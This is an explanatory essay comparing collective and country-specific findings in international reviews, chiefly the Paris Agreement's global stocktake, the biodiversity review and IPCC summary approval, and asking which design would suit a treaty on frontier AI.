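# Collective and country-specific findings in global stocktakes, and which suits an AI regime

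## What a global review can say, and about whom

A global stocktake is a periodic international review of states' progress towards the aims of an agreement. Used alone, the term means the review that the parties to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, carry out every five years under Article 14. Its conclusions are collective findings, which are published conclusions about all the parties together that identify no single state. Many other international reviews produce country-specific findings, which are published conclusions about one named state, whether a fact, a judgement, a grade or a place on a list.

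Negotiators who set up a review have to decide whether it will publish collective or country-specific findings. The decision is seldom technical, because the governments that write the rules care a good deal about how an official document describes them by name. Negotiators of an agreement on advanced AI would face the same choice, and most of the experience they could draw on comes from other fields.

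### Pledges and stocktakes

Pledge-and-review is a treaty design in which each state sets its own commitments and the parties review them all at intervals. In climate policy it replaced the stricter approach of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, under which industrialised countries bargained with one another over precise emission cuts. The political scientist Robert Keohane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer report that the United States refused to ratify the protocol, Australia waited ten years to do so, and Canada ratified, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew. For Paris, each government could submit a pledge in whatever format and detail it liked, and by December 2015 pledges covered 187 countries, which produced 95% of global emissions. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, say that this reversed governments' incentives, because a government could be embarrassed by missing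 a Kyoto target but at Paris would be embarrassed to arrive without a pledge. In exchange, the agreement was vague, since it did not bind the parties to carry out their pledges.

Each Paris party writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* requires each new NDC to go beyond the last and to reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", but the party decides what that is. (UNFCCC is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of 1992, and also the name used for its secretariat.) The secretariat keeps the NDCs in a public registry and adds them up. UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025), updated that November, put the total for 2035 at about 12% below 2019 emissions. A year later the total came to 6%, a tenth of the cut that scientists think necessary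 to hold warming to 1.5°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. Most of the NDCs due in 2025 came in significantly late, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Climate Change Conference* (2025) records, and several countries had sent none by that year's summit.

The global stocktake is the review half of the design. Article 14 requires the parties to assess "the collective progress" towards the treaty's goals. UNFCCC's *The First Global Stocktake* describes the first round, which ran from 2021 to 2023. The secretariat and other bodies gathered information, which delegates and experts then discussed in three technical dialogues. The two facilitators, one from South Africa and one from the United States, wrote a synthesis, and governments negotiated and adopted a decision at the Dubai summit. The governments concluded that climate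 action had become nearly universal but was insufficient, and that the world was off track for the long-term goals. Each government is supposed to take that conclusion into account in its next NDC, but it decides how. The rules the parties set keep the stocktake from singling out any one of them. A second round opened in Antalya on 18 November 2026 and will end in 2028.

### Frontier AI and host states

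Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, translating and answering medical questions, unlike a program that only plays chess. The models that count as frontier this year will be ordinary in a year or two, so a reviewer under any treaty would be measuring a group of models that keeps changing.

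A host state is one whose jurisdiction covers frontier AI developers or the computing clusters they train on. If a developer has its headquarters in one country and rents a cluster in another, both are host states. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so every party to a climate treaty has something to report about its own conduct, but very few countries are host states. In those few, private companies usually build the AI systems, so a review of frontier AI might have to deal with firms as well as governments.

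### Four choices inside one finding

Whoever designs a review makes four largely separate choices about its findings: whom they are about, what they contain, who writes them, and what happens afterwards.

A finding may be about everyone, a group, one state or one company. A finding about a group is much more specific than one about the whole world, but any one member can still suppose that the others are at fault. For example, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2025) found that the members of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, were collectively off track for their own 2030 targets. These members, excluding the African Union, produce 77% of the world's emissions.

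The mildest finding a review can make is a plain fact, such as the date on which a state filed its report. An adequacy judgement is a finding on whether a state's pledge or conduct is enough. This differs from a finding that the state did what it promised, since a government that pledges next to nothing and delivers it has kept its word. The Paris Agreement does provide for country-specific review, outside the stocktake. Under Article 13 of the Agreement, technical experts examine each party's reports and its progress towards its own NDC, and they identify areas for improvement. Their task under the article does not include judging whether the NDC was ambitious enough. A review can also go beyond judgements in words and issue grades, which place states on a common scale, or lists, which separate states that meet a criterion from those that do not.

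A factual statement can reveal more than its writers intend. In a footnote to its 2025 update, the UNFCCC secretariat named the 50 parties that had filed or revised an NDC in the preceding weeks. It passed no judgement on any of them, but anyone could use the footnote and the public registry to work out which parties had submitted nothing.

The author may be a panel of independent experts, a secretariat, or other states. When states examine one another, usually with a secretariat's help, the process is called peer review. It also matters who can block a text. Under a rule of government approval, a body publishes a report only once state delegates have agreed to its wording. Two texts from November 2026 show how much authorship can change a finding based on the same number. The draft closing decision of that month's climate summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026),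 would have had the parties acknowledge "significant collective progress", with warming of about 2.6°C if they carry out their plans in full, against more than 4°C in some projections from before the treaty. Climate Action Tracker's independent analysis, *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), also projected 2.6°C if governments meet all their 2030 and 2035 targets, but concluded that collective action had "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". Both texts describe governments in the aggregate. The summit could not adopt even the more favourable one, as the UN's climate chief, Stiell (2026), confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*. The draft covered much else, and an earlier version had divided delegates over fossil fuels, finance and science, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Deadlock Persists As Countries Launch New 'Climate Reality Check'*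 (2026).

A finding may have no consequences, require a state to reply or produce a new plan, or lead to a loss of money or market access. The Paris Agreement is near the mild end of this range, since the treaty requires its compliance committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The usual contrast is with trade, where members of the World Trade Organization can withdraw benefits from a state that breaks the rules. As Keohane and Oppenheimer observe, nobody can withhold a more stable climate from a country that did nothing to bring it about. Where there is no formal penalty, a reviewer may have to rely on naming and shaming, which means publicly identifying a state as falling short so that other states, or its own citizens, press it to change.

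### From an anonymous total to a list

Findings can be ranked roughly by how much they expose a state, depending on their subject and content. Suppose that under an agreement, each state pledges what share of frontier models it will test before their developers release them. Norland, an invented host state, pledges to test four models in ten. Ten models appear there in the first year, and Norland tests four. Reviewers could report on that year in any of these forms.

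| Form | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Anonymous total | The parties together tested 15 of the 25 frontier models that developers released this year. |
| Group total | The three largest host states together tested 10 of their 20 models. |
| Named fact | Norland tested four of its ten models. |
| Named judgement | Norland's pledge to test four models in ten is too weak for the aim of this agreement. |
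| Grade | Norland, testing before release: D. |
| List | States under increased monitoring: Norland, Estmark. |

All six sentences can be true at once. Norland has done exactly what it promised, so a reviewer who checks only whether states keep their promises would find no fault. The total of 15 in 25 does not show that one state tested well under half. The named fact gives readers Norland's figure but leaves them to choose a standard to judge it by. In the named judgement the reviewers apply a standard themselves, which gives Norland's diplomats something to dispute. The move from named fact to named judgement is probably the largest step on the scale.

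Grades and lists add less information than they seem to. The D is cruder than the sentence above it, but a journalist can compare it with Estmark's C without reading either report. A list is simpler still, and gives outsiders such as banks, investors or customs officers a reason to treat the states on it differently. The order of the scale is therefore only approximate, since a list with no consequences may trouble a government less than one damning paragraph from respected experts.

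### Participation and pressure

The case for collective findings and the case for country-specific ones rest on two claims about how governments behave. Both are open to testing.

The participation claim is that naming states makes them less willing to join an agreement, report under it or stay in it. A government that expects a bad finding under its own name also expects the opposition, the press and rival states to quote it, and weighs that harm against the consequences of staying out. If it does join, it still controls most of the information reviewers depend on, and can send it late, incomplete or not at all. Less visibly, it can pledge so little that it cannot fail. *Considerations and Recommendations for the Belém Mission to 1.5*, from the American climate think tank C2ES, similarly warns that pressing countries to raise their NDCs may lead them to hold off on submitting ambitious ones.

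States take precautions against being measured. When the Paris parties adopted indicators for adaptation to climate change at Belém in 2025, they wrote into the decision, as published by UNFCCC, that the indicators shall create no benchmarks or evaluation criteria and establish no compliance frameworks. The indicators named no country, but the parties were guarding against how they might later be used. Kyoto's refusals and exits are ambiguous evidence for the participation claim, because states there faced both costly negotiated targets and the embarrassment of missing them, and we cannot separate their effects using the record.

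According to the pressure claim, anonymity weakens a review because no government has to answer for a shared shortfall. Pledge-and-review has little besides this pressure to make governments act. Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that it can succeed only with enough transparency to give governments "a reputational stake in taking costly actions"; otherwise they expect governments to break their pledges unobserved and issue misleading statements. They also describe how human rights campaigners use international norms to hold their own government to standards it has accepted. A campaigner can do this far more easily with a finding about her own country. Reciprocity also requires naming countries, because a state that wants to respond to another's failure must know which state failed.

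Countries can all agree on a collective total without any of them having to act. *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (Roychowdhury, 2026) reported that, at the launch of the second stocktake, countries accepted that the world was off track but disagreed over who should pay. A total can also hide the reasons it changed, as when the pledged cut fell from 12% to 6%. Hürriyet Daily News traced the lower figure in part to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement, and noted that the secretariat had earlier had to estimate many pledges that governments had not yet filed. Without those details, a reader would conclude that the world had halved its effort.

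Some evidence fits both claims. When the secretariat collected opinions on the first stocktake, almost all the parties that replied called it a success (UNFCCC 2024). They may have valued it because it kept everyone involved, or because it made no uncomfortable demands of them individually. The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice, although the stocktake names no state, but one country's withdrawals do not settle much either. A fair test of the participation claim would compare refusals, missing reports and withdrawals across reviews that name states and reviews that do not, and would examine the reasons governments gave. A test of the pressure claim would examine whether governments change policy more often after a finding about them than after a finding about everyone, and whether anyone at home or abroad used the finding against them.

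Both claims may be true, in which case a designer has to weigh one loss against the other. The balance could be quite different for AI, because two states hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters. A collective finding would identify them almost as clearly as naming them would, and if either left, the reviewers would have much less to review.

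## The Paris global stocktake and its rule against singling out parties

The Paris parties adopted their rule against singling anyone out in 2018, but the dispute behind it began earlier. In 2013 governments invited one another to prepare pledges for the treaty they hoped to conclude in Paris at the end of 2015. Negotiators called these pledges intended nationally determined contributions, and most of them later became the first NDCs. Developed countries wanted to assess the pledges before anyone signed the treaty, and this proposal became one of the main disputes at the climate summit in Lima in December 2014.

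### The assessment that Lima dropped

Under the developed countries' plan, governments would submit their pledges early in 2015, and a review that June would examine whether the pledges were together enough to keep warming below 2°C. If they fell short, governments would still have six months to raise them before the Paris conference, after which they would have little reason to do so. Supporters also expected scrutiny to improve the pledges. Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator, had argued in a London speech in October 2013 that countries would make their best offers if they knew everyone else would examine them.

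The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group that includes China, India and Malaysia, led the resistance. Raman (2014) sets out the group's case in *Comments on the Lima COP20 decision on the Durban Platform*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that sympathised with the group. The group held that the 2013 decision had limited Lima's work on the pledges to settling what information should accompany them, which left no room for an assessment. It also thought the plan lopsided, because reviewers would have examined what developing countries offered to do about their emissions and pressed them to do more, but would not have examined the money and technology that developed countries meant to provide. The group questioned how a country could say what it would do before it knew what help it would get.

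These complaints rested on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, set out in the 1992 parent treaty, that the countries that industrialised first should do more. Many developing countries believed that richer governments were using the pledges to weaken that principle before the real bargaining over Paris had begun. Raman records that some of them still supported an assessment.

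The assessment would formally have covered only the pledges' combined total. But a draft of 8 December also let parties send one another written questions about their pledges, to be answered within four weeks, and let outside observers post analyses on the UNFCCC website. Large emitters could therefore have expected a lot of scrutiny of their individual pledges that spring.

The negotiators could not agree on a text, and on the last day Peru's environment minister, who was presiding, took over the drafting. The summit adopted the minister's version at about 1 a.m. on 14 December. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Lima Climate Change Conference* (2014) reports that the text settled the pledges' scope, the information to accompany them, and the secretariat's duties, which were to publish the pledges and report on their "aggregate effect" by 1 November 2015. The text left each government to judge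 whether its own pledge was fair and ambitious, and to explain why if it wished.

The secretariat's report covered 119 pledges made on behalf of 147 parties. In Paris the governments noted with concern that the pledges implied emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, when meeting the 2°C goal required about 40 billion. This was the first official collective finding on the Paris pledges, and it did not oblige any particular party to act.

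The Lima talks only partly support the participation claim. Governments did resist scrutiny, including the world's largest emitter, but the objections Raman reports were mostly about who would be examined and on what, with little about embarrassment. Governments may have had unstated motives, but if they meant what they said, an assessment that covered finance as well as emissions might have met less resistance.

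### The wording of the rule

The treaty kept the Lima compromise, which provided for an official total but no official judgment of any party's share. Article 14 limits the stocktake to collective progress and requires the parties to carry it out in a "comprehensive and facilitative manner". In UN usage, a "facilitative" process is meant to help states and does not punish them. The outcome "shall inform" the parties as they update their actions, but they update them "in a nationally determined manner".

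Article 14 does not expressly forbid a stocktake from mentioning a country. The parties added a restriction on singling out countries in December 2018, when they adopted the detailed rules in decision 19/CMA.1 at Katowice, Poland. Paragraph 14 of the decision emphasises that the stocktake's outputs should assess collective progress and "have no individual Party focus". It also requires them to be "non-policy prescriptive", so a stocktake may describe options but should not instruct any government to choose one.

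The rule applies only to the stocktake's outputs, the documents produced at the end, so a delegate can still criticise another country by name during the discussions. It uses "should", which is weaker than "shall" in treaty drafting. Because it bars only a focus on individual countries, the parties could still discuss groups of countries, and later did.

The decision also lists the inputs that the stocktake will consider and specifies that it will consider them "at a collective level". Each party reports on its own emissions, policies and finance, and the secretariat and the experts combine these reports. The country figures remain public, but anyone who uses them to trace a shortfall to particular countries does so without the authority of the official review.

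### The 2023 outcome and the pledges that followed

The Dubai decision of December 2023 shows how governments write under this rule. They found the world off track and recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. They then called on all parties to contribute to global efforts, including tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, doubling the average annual rate of improvement in energy efficiency, and transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

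No country received a share of any of these targets. Tripling world capacity does not require every country to triple its own, since a country that already runs on hydropower may have little left to do and another may need to build ten times what it has. The parties were to contribute in a nationally determined manner, according to their different circumstances. Almost any energy policy can count as a contribution under those terms, and an official reviewer has no basis for calling one too small.

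The decision criticised no party by name, but it criticised developed countries as a group for cutting emissions too little before 2020 and for failing to mobilise the $100 billion a year in climate finance that they had promised by that date. At Lima, developing countries had wanted the review to cover what rich countries owed, and in Dubai they got a collective finding on it.

The next round of NDCs was supposed to respond to this outcome. Only about a dozen of the 195 parties met the deadline of 10 February 2025. By the end of September, 64 had filed, and by the secretariat's November update, 113 had. On 18 November 2026, UNFCCC put the number at 167 in the draft closing decision that the Antalya summit failed to adopt. More than two dozen parties had still filed nothing, 21 months after the deadline. The draft commended the 167 and urged the rest to file as soon as possible, without listing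 either group.

In its 2025 synthesis report, which covered the first 64 parties to file, the secretariat counted 88% as indicating that the stocktake's outcome had informed their NDC. This is weak evidence of influence, because the agreement requires NDCs to be informed by the stocktake and a government can easily write that its own was. The form of the pledges is somewhat better evidence. The Dubai decision had encouraged economy-wide targets, and 89% of those parties now had one, compared with 81% in their previous NDCs, though some might have broadened their targets anyway.

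The total is much less encouraging. By late 2026 the pledges amounted to a 6% cut, compared with the 60% in the Dubai decision. The American departure accounts for part of the gap, and no one can know whether the pledges would have been even weaker without a stocktake. But the collective finding was clear, and nearly every government had agreed to it. Their response gives little support to the idea that governments will close a shared gap once they have acknowledged it together.

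### Where Paris does examine one party at a time

Three other procedures under the agreement do produce documents about single countries. Negotiators wrote limits into each, and most of these limits restrict judgments about whether a country is doing enough.

Each party must submit a transparency report every two years on its emissions and its progress towards its NDC, although the least developed countries and small island states may choose when to submit theirs. Technical experts review each report and publish conclusions that name the country. They can find that an inventory omits a source of methane or that a party has not explained how it measures progress, and can recommend a correction. The Katowice rules bar them from making political judgements and from reviewing the adequacy of a party's NDC, its domestic policies or its support to others.

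The party then goes through what the agreement calls a facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. Other parties send written questions, and its delegates present their record at a public session and answer more questions there. This is the closest thing in the Paris system to peer review, and it partly revives the exchange of questions that governments discarded in Lima in 2014. One government can ask another an awkward question about its coal plants, but the governments present reach no conclusion about the country. The secretariat afterwards publishes the questions, the answers and a procedural summary.

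The third body is the compliance committee, a group of 12 experts that the parties set up under Article 15. It opens a case automatically when a party has failed to communicate an NDC, submit a required report or take part in the questioning. It can then talk to the government, help it find funding, recommend an action plan, or issue a finding of fact. It can therefore find that a named country has not filed its NDC. In these automatic cases the committee cannot consider what the documents contain, so it cannot open a case over a weak NDC that was filed on time. It can look into serious and persistent inconsistencies in a party's reporting only if the party consents.

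| Procedure | What it can publish about a named party | What is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expert review | Gaps and errors in a report, progress towards the party's own NDC, recommended improvements | Whether the NDC, policies or support are adequate |
| Multilateral consideration | Other parties' questions, the party's answers, a procedural summary | Any agreed conclusion about the party |
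| Article 15 committee | That a required document is missing, with recommendations | The contents of the document |

Participation in these procedures has been respectable but incomplete. In the unadopted Antalya draft, UNFCCC counted 140 first transparency reports, due at the end of 2024, along with 112 expert reviews and 80 parties going through the multilateral questioning. Being named has evidently not stopped most governments from reporting, but we should be careful about inferring too much from that, because these reviews name countries in a way that is almost certain not to embarrass them. They show that states will accept named facts and technical criticism. The Paris process has never tested whether the same states would accept a named judgement on their ambition.

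Independent organisations publish such judgements on their own authority, using largely the same reports.

### A court's answer on single pledges

No Paris body may judge whether an NDC is adequate, but the agreement still contains a standard for judging it, according to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the court rejected several governments' argument that the content of an NDC was for each party to decide. The General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu.

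The judges held unanimously that a party's discretion over its NDC is limited. Each party must act with due diligence, a legal standard of serious effort that the Court described as stringent here, and its NDC must represent its highest possible ambition. Together, the NDCs must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A state that falls below the standard may commit an internationally wrongful act, with the usual legal consequences, which can include reparation to injured states.

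The Court relied on decisions that the parties had adopted together, including the outcome of the first stocktake, to establish that 1.5°C was the operative goal. The stocktake outcome was written to avoid focusing on any party, but it became part of the standard for judging each of them. Governments that agree to a collective finding because it seems harmless may be supplying evidence for a later case about one state.

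The opinion does not show how to get from the collective total to the individual pledge, which would be difficult even without diplomatic constraints. Suppose that two countries must together cut 30 units of emissions, and each pledges 10. The collective shortfall is 10, however the cuts are shared. If the cuts should be equal, each country is 5 short. If the older industrial country should make two-thirds of the cuts because of its past emissions, it is 10 short and the other has pledged its full share. The Court held that the standard varies with a state's historical emissions, level of development and circumstances, but it gave no formula for combining them. A reviewer who calls a country's pledge inadequate has to choose a formula, and the country can always object to that choice.

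The Court did not apply its standard to any state either, leaving that to cases about a particular country and its facts. Such a case needs a court with jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Advisory opinions are also not binding, though national courts and opposing lawyers can cite them. Since 2025 it has been settled, as far as an advisory opinion can settle it, that a single country's pledge is open to legal judgement, but the stocktake still may not judge one.

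### The withdrawal of the United States

If the participation claim is right, a review that names no country should help keep states in an agreement. The United States is the hardest case for this claim. It joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in November 2020 and rejoined the following February. It gave notice of withdrawal again in January 2025, and left on 27 January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the country out of the agreement's parent treaty.

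The stocktake had never published a finding about the United States, and Trump did not complain of one. In his 2017 speech announcing the first withdrawal, he objected to the cost to American workers, the payments to the Green Climate Fund, and the agreement's allowing China and India to keep increasing their emissions. In the 2025 order, he similarly objected to sending taxpayers' money to countries that the order said did not need or deserve it. Both withdrawals followed a change of president, and the Biden administration had rejoined when the Katowice rule was already in force. Since the review stayed the same while American membership changed three times, its design cannot explain the changes.

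The American withdrawals show that anonymity is not enough to keep a large state in the agreement when its government objects to it for other reasons. Anonymity may still have helped keep other states in. When the second withdrawal took effect, the only other members of the parent treaty outside Paris were Iran, Libya and Yemen, which had never ratified. If the review had graded governments, more of them might have left, or some might have pledged less. The American case is not evidence for or against this.

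Trump's 2017 case for leaving the Paris Agreement does expose a weakness of collective findings, though. He relied on a comparison between countries, and the official review contained none that could be used to answer him. A collective total can't reassure a government that suspects others of cheating or doing too little, even when the suspicion is wrong. Country-specific findings might therefore help participation by showing a reluctant state that its rivals are keeping their commitments. The usual claim about participation leaves this out.

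When the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement, the global total of pledges lost its commitment to cut emissions 61–66% from 2005 levels by 2035, which the outgoing Biden administration had submitted in December 2024. The country also stopped supplying material for the individual reviews, and it missed the April 2025 deadline for its annual emissions inventory nine months before the withdrawal was final. It still has a customary legal duty not to cause significant climate harm, because the International Court of Justice had held that customary law binds states outside the treaties.

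### The second stocktake

The second stocktake began with a ministerial meeting at COP31 in Antalya and will end in 2028, too late to affect the 2030 targets much but in time for the next NDCs. The Katowice rules still apply, and governments are already arguing over what a stocktake should contain if it cannot single out any party.

Timing has become part of that argument. Warming is on course to pass 1.5°C, at least for a while, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, is preparing its next set of reports. Roychowdhury found that developed countries and the least developed countries both wanted those reports without delay, while major developing economies opposed a rushed timetable. Roychowdhury also describes developed countries pressing for a faster move away from fossil fuels, to keep any period above 1.5°C short, and developing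 countries asking for grants, technology and attention to past failures.

These positions are similar to those at Lima twelve years earlier. The supporters differ slightly, since the poorest countries, which stand to lose most from warming, are siding with the rich ones on the science. Major developing economies have reason to be wary even though the stocktake cannot name them, because new evidence that emissions must fall faster would point mainly to the countries that emit most.

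The rest of the summit suggested that a text can be hard to adopt even when it leaves names out. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" in the final hours because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries were also unhappy with the lack of progress on finance. The summit overran and became the longest in the history of the process, though delegates adopted many other items.

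Parties disagreed over what should follow from the draft's estimate of 2.6°C of warming. Any dispute over the estimate itself was too minor to explain the collapse. The draft also repeated the criticism of developed countries as a group for their emissions before 2020. Because the pact was rejected, neither passage is an agreed finding.

### The biodiversity review

Governments have also tried this for biodiversity. In 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty with 196 members, adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for halting and reversing the loss of nature by 2030. It replaced 20 global targets set in 2010, none of which the parties had fully met, according to a 2020 UN assessment. The new framework includes a scheduled review at its halfway point.

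Governments also argued over how that review should work. According to IDDRI, a French policy institute, a major sticking point at the 2024 summit in Cali, Colombia, was how to balance openness to outsiders with keeping the process party-led and non-intrusive. The parties settled the matter when the summit resumed in Rome in February 2025. Their decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Mechanisms for planning, monitoring, reporting and review* (2025), provides for a review of collective progress "with no focus on individual Parties and respecting their policy space".

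The restriction on the biodiversity review is stricter than the Paris wording because it covers the whole review, while the Katowice paragraph covers only the stocktake's outputs. The follow-up is looser, since governments "may" take the biodiversity review into account when they revise their national plans, whereas the outcome of a stocktake "shall inform" the Paris parties. The biodiversity convention also allows countries to review another country, but this is voluntary.

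The evidence for the review came mostly from governments' own reports. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Draft global report on collective progress* (2026) used national reports from 129 parties that had arrived by early March, a week after the deadline. That was more than in any previous round, and a much higher rate of punctuality than the Paris parties achieved with their NDCs. Neither collective review names laggards, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps that a progress report commits a government to less than a new emissions target does.

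The draft also shows that the result depends heavily on how reviewers combine the reports. For the target of restoring 30% of degraded ecosystems, governments rated 43% of their closely related national targets as on track. The secretariat weighted these answers so that each party counted equally, whatever its size or number of targets. Luxembourg's rating of its own progress would therefore count as much as Brazil's. Climate totals add up tonnes instead, so a large emitter affects the result far more than a small one.

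If a collective review of frontier AI counted every party equally, an average of nearly 200 answers would hide those of the two states with most of the computing power. Weighting the answers by computing power would make those two states identifiable again.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, launched the final report in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026) gives its main figures. Nearly 90% of the parties had set national targets and more than 70% had submitted reports, but governments judged that fewer than half of the targets they assessed were on track. Many had set targets for rewarding conservation, but far fewer had promised to reduce the subsidies that harm it. A citizen would have to look up her government's filings to learn which group it belonged to.

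The parties completed the review in Yerevan, Armenia, at the end of that month. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that they noted "with deep concern" that the world would miss the 2030 goal and targets unless action accelerated rapidly. They also adopted a list of priorities, including harmful subsidies and support for developing countries. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) presents this as a shared response and identifies no country as falling behind.

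The global report did criticize developed countries as a group, finding that they had missed their commitment to raise at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. The Dubai decision had similarly faulted them over climate finance. Both promises were joint and had a figure and a date, so reviewers could record the failure without deciding how much each country should have paid. The United States, which has never ratified the convention, was not bound by the nature promise.

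The review could name individual countries when it reported successes. For the restoration target, the Convention on Biological Diversity's June draft listed two, Germany's rewetting of peatlands and Brazil's plan for recovering native vegetation. The secretariat was developing such case studies with the governments concerned and planned to send each government the text about itself for review. Delegates in Yerevan were almost as careful about identifying possible donors. Some large economies wanted more countries to help pay for conservation, and the parties eventually agreed that a government interested in joining the list of donors could say so in confidential, bilateral consultations.

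## Which country facts climate and AI science panels publish

Written rules bar the climate and biodiversity reviews from focusing on any one country. Scientific panels usually have no such rule. Governments ask them, as they ask the stocktake, not to prescribe policies, but a panel can still publish a table of emissions or computing power by country. This section compares a climate panel, whose summary for policymakers needs governments' agreement on its wording, with an AI panel, whose report governments cannot alter.

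### Line-by-line approval

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, assesses published research and does none of its own. Every few years, its volunteer authors write an assessment in three volumes, the third of which covers ways to limit emissions. The 2014 edition of that volume had more than 2,000 pages, which the authors condensed into a 33-page Summary for Policymakers. Governments approve this summary line by line, but they "accept" the chapters and a Technical Summary of about 100 pages without negotiating the wording.

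Delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to do this. IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describes the routine in its *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Governments propose changes to a sentence, and the authors, who are present, explain what the evidence will support. If the full meeting can't agree, a smaller contact group tries to negotiate wording that everyone can accept. Stavins, a Harvard economist who had jointly led the chapter on international cooperation, adds in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that a single dissenting country can halt the process until the others satisfy it.

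Approval does not always remove the point of a sentence. The authors' draft attributed 80% of the growth in greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia asked to start the period in 1970 and to drop the words "fossil fuels". The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, warned delegates that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility". They eventually approved a longer sentence, which attributed about 78% of the increase since 1970 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and a similar share since 2000. This kept the finding but made it harder to quote. Several developing countries also tried to remove the estimate that global emissions would have to fall by 40–70% by 2050 for a likely chance of staying below 2°C, but it stayed in.

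### The figures that delegates cut

Findings about groups of countries did worse. The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income groups. This showed that emissions from industrialised countries had recently begun to level off, while those from upper-middle-income countries, including China, were growing rapidly (Pidcock, 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*).

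A contact group argued about the income groups over three days. Near the end, the authors offered to keep four similar groups but use the word "income" only in a footnote, and several countries refused that too. The co-chairs then had the contact group delete four figures. One showed carbon dioxide emissions by region. The other three used income groups to show total emissions, their trend over time, and the difference between counting carbon dioxide where people burn the fuel and where they consume the goods. Delegates also cut two paragraphs and part of a third. One country asked to keep at least the references to the chapters containing the deleted material, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and the references were deleted too.

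All of this concerned groups of countries. Germany also tried to restore an earlier draft's statement that ten countries had produced about 70% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 2010. IISD reports that the statement did not name the countries, but governments could not agree on it either.

### The objectors' reasons

Thirteen governments recorded reservations about the income groups when the IPCC accepted the full report: the Bahamas, Bolivia, Egypt, India, Iraq, Jordan, Malaysia, the Maldives, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela. The official record (IPCC, 2014) includes most of their statements, several of which are nearly identical. China and Brazil had argued against the groups during the week but did not record reservations.

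The technical complaint was about countries that change income groups. The method assigned each country to a group by its income at one date and kept it there for all four decades. South Korea was poor in 1970 and rich by 2010, but it counts as a high-income country throughout, so the emissions from its industrialisation appear as growth in the rich world. The method also makes growth look more like a property of the group than it is. Some countries are in the upper-middle group because they industrialised quickly, so the rapid rise in the group's emissions is not very surprising.

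This objection is reasonable, but it gives less support to the objectors' own proposal, which was to divide the world into developed and developing countries, or to use the lists attached to the 1992 climate treaty or a set of five regions. These groups are also fixed, although the treaty's lists were not based on 2010 incomes. The authors replied that such divisions would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions had stayed low.

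The political complaint was simpler. Raman, in *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting*, reports that developing countries saw the income groups as an attempt to divide them before the negotiations. The Paris conference was 20 months away, and the 1992 lists still largely determined which countries had to cut emissions and which could ask for help. Raman also reports that some developed countries called the data the "weapon" they needed. The World Bank counted Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Bahamas as high-income at the time, so the new groups would have put them alongside Germany and the United States. Bolivia, in an unusually frank reservation, allowed that the classification might suit scientific results but held that it "may not be equally appropriate from the policy-making perspective".

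Rich countries cut text too. Stavins describes a contact group that started work on the international cooperation section at about 11 p.m. on the last night, with two hours to finish. The group removed almost three-quarters of the text, including nearly all the examples, because it had to delete any sentence that made even one government uncomfortable. Stavins blamed no particular country. Many delegates were climate negotiators, and the IPCC was asking them to approve an assessment of research about their own negotiations. According to Raman, the United States refused to describe the UN climate convention in the same section as the "primary" forum for the problem.

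Readers can still find the deleted material in the Technical Summary and the chapters, where governments had no power over the wording and nine figures based on income groups remained. The objectors identified each of these figures in their reservations, which the IPCC printed in its own record, so readers can use that record to find them.

### Censorship or a dispute over categories

That July, the journal *Science* published three articles by people who had worked on the volume. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi were the most critical. Pidcock quotes them as saying that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust after years of review. Victor also stressed that the full report was unchanged. In a 2014 interview with National Geographic, he said that intergovernmental bodies that need consensus are very bad at politically difficult topics,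 and that there is no obvious way to fix this.

Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, thought it was misleadingly simple to talk of government overreach. How countries are grouped can suggest how to divide responsibility among them, so governments had some reason to contest the groupings. Dubash and his colleagues wanted to keep the approval process because it gives governments a stake in the summary that they would not have in an ordinary technical report. They also called for scientists and governments to discuss choices such as how to group countries before the last week.

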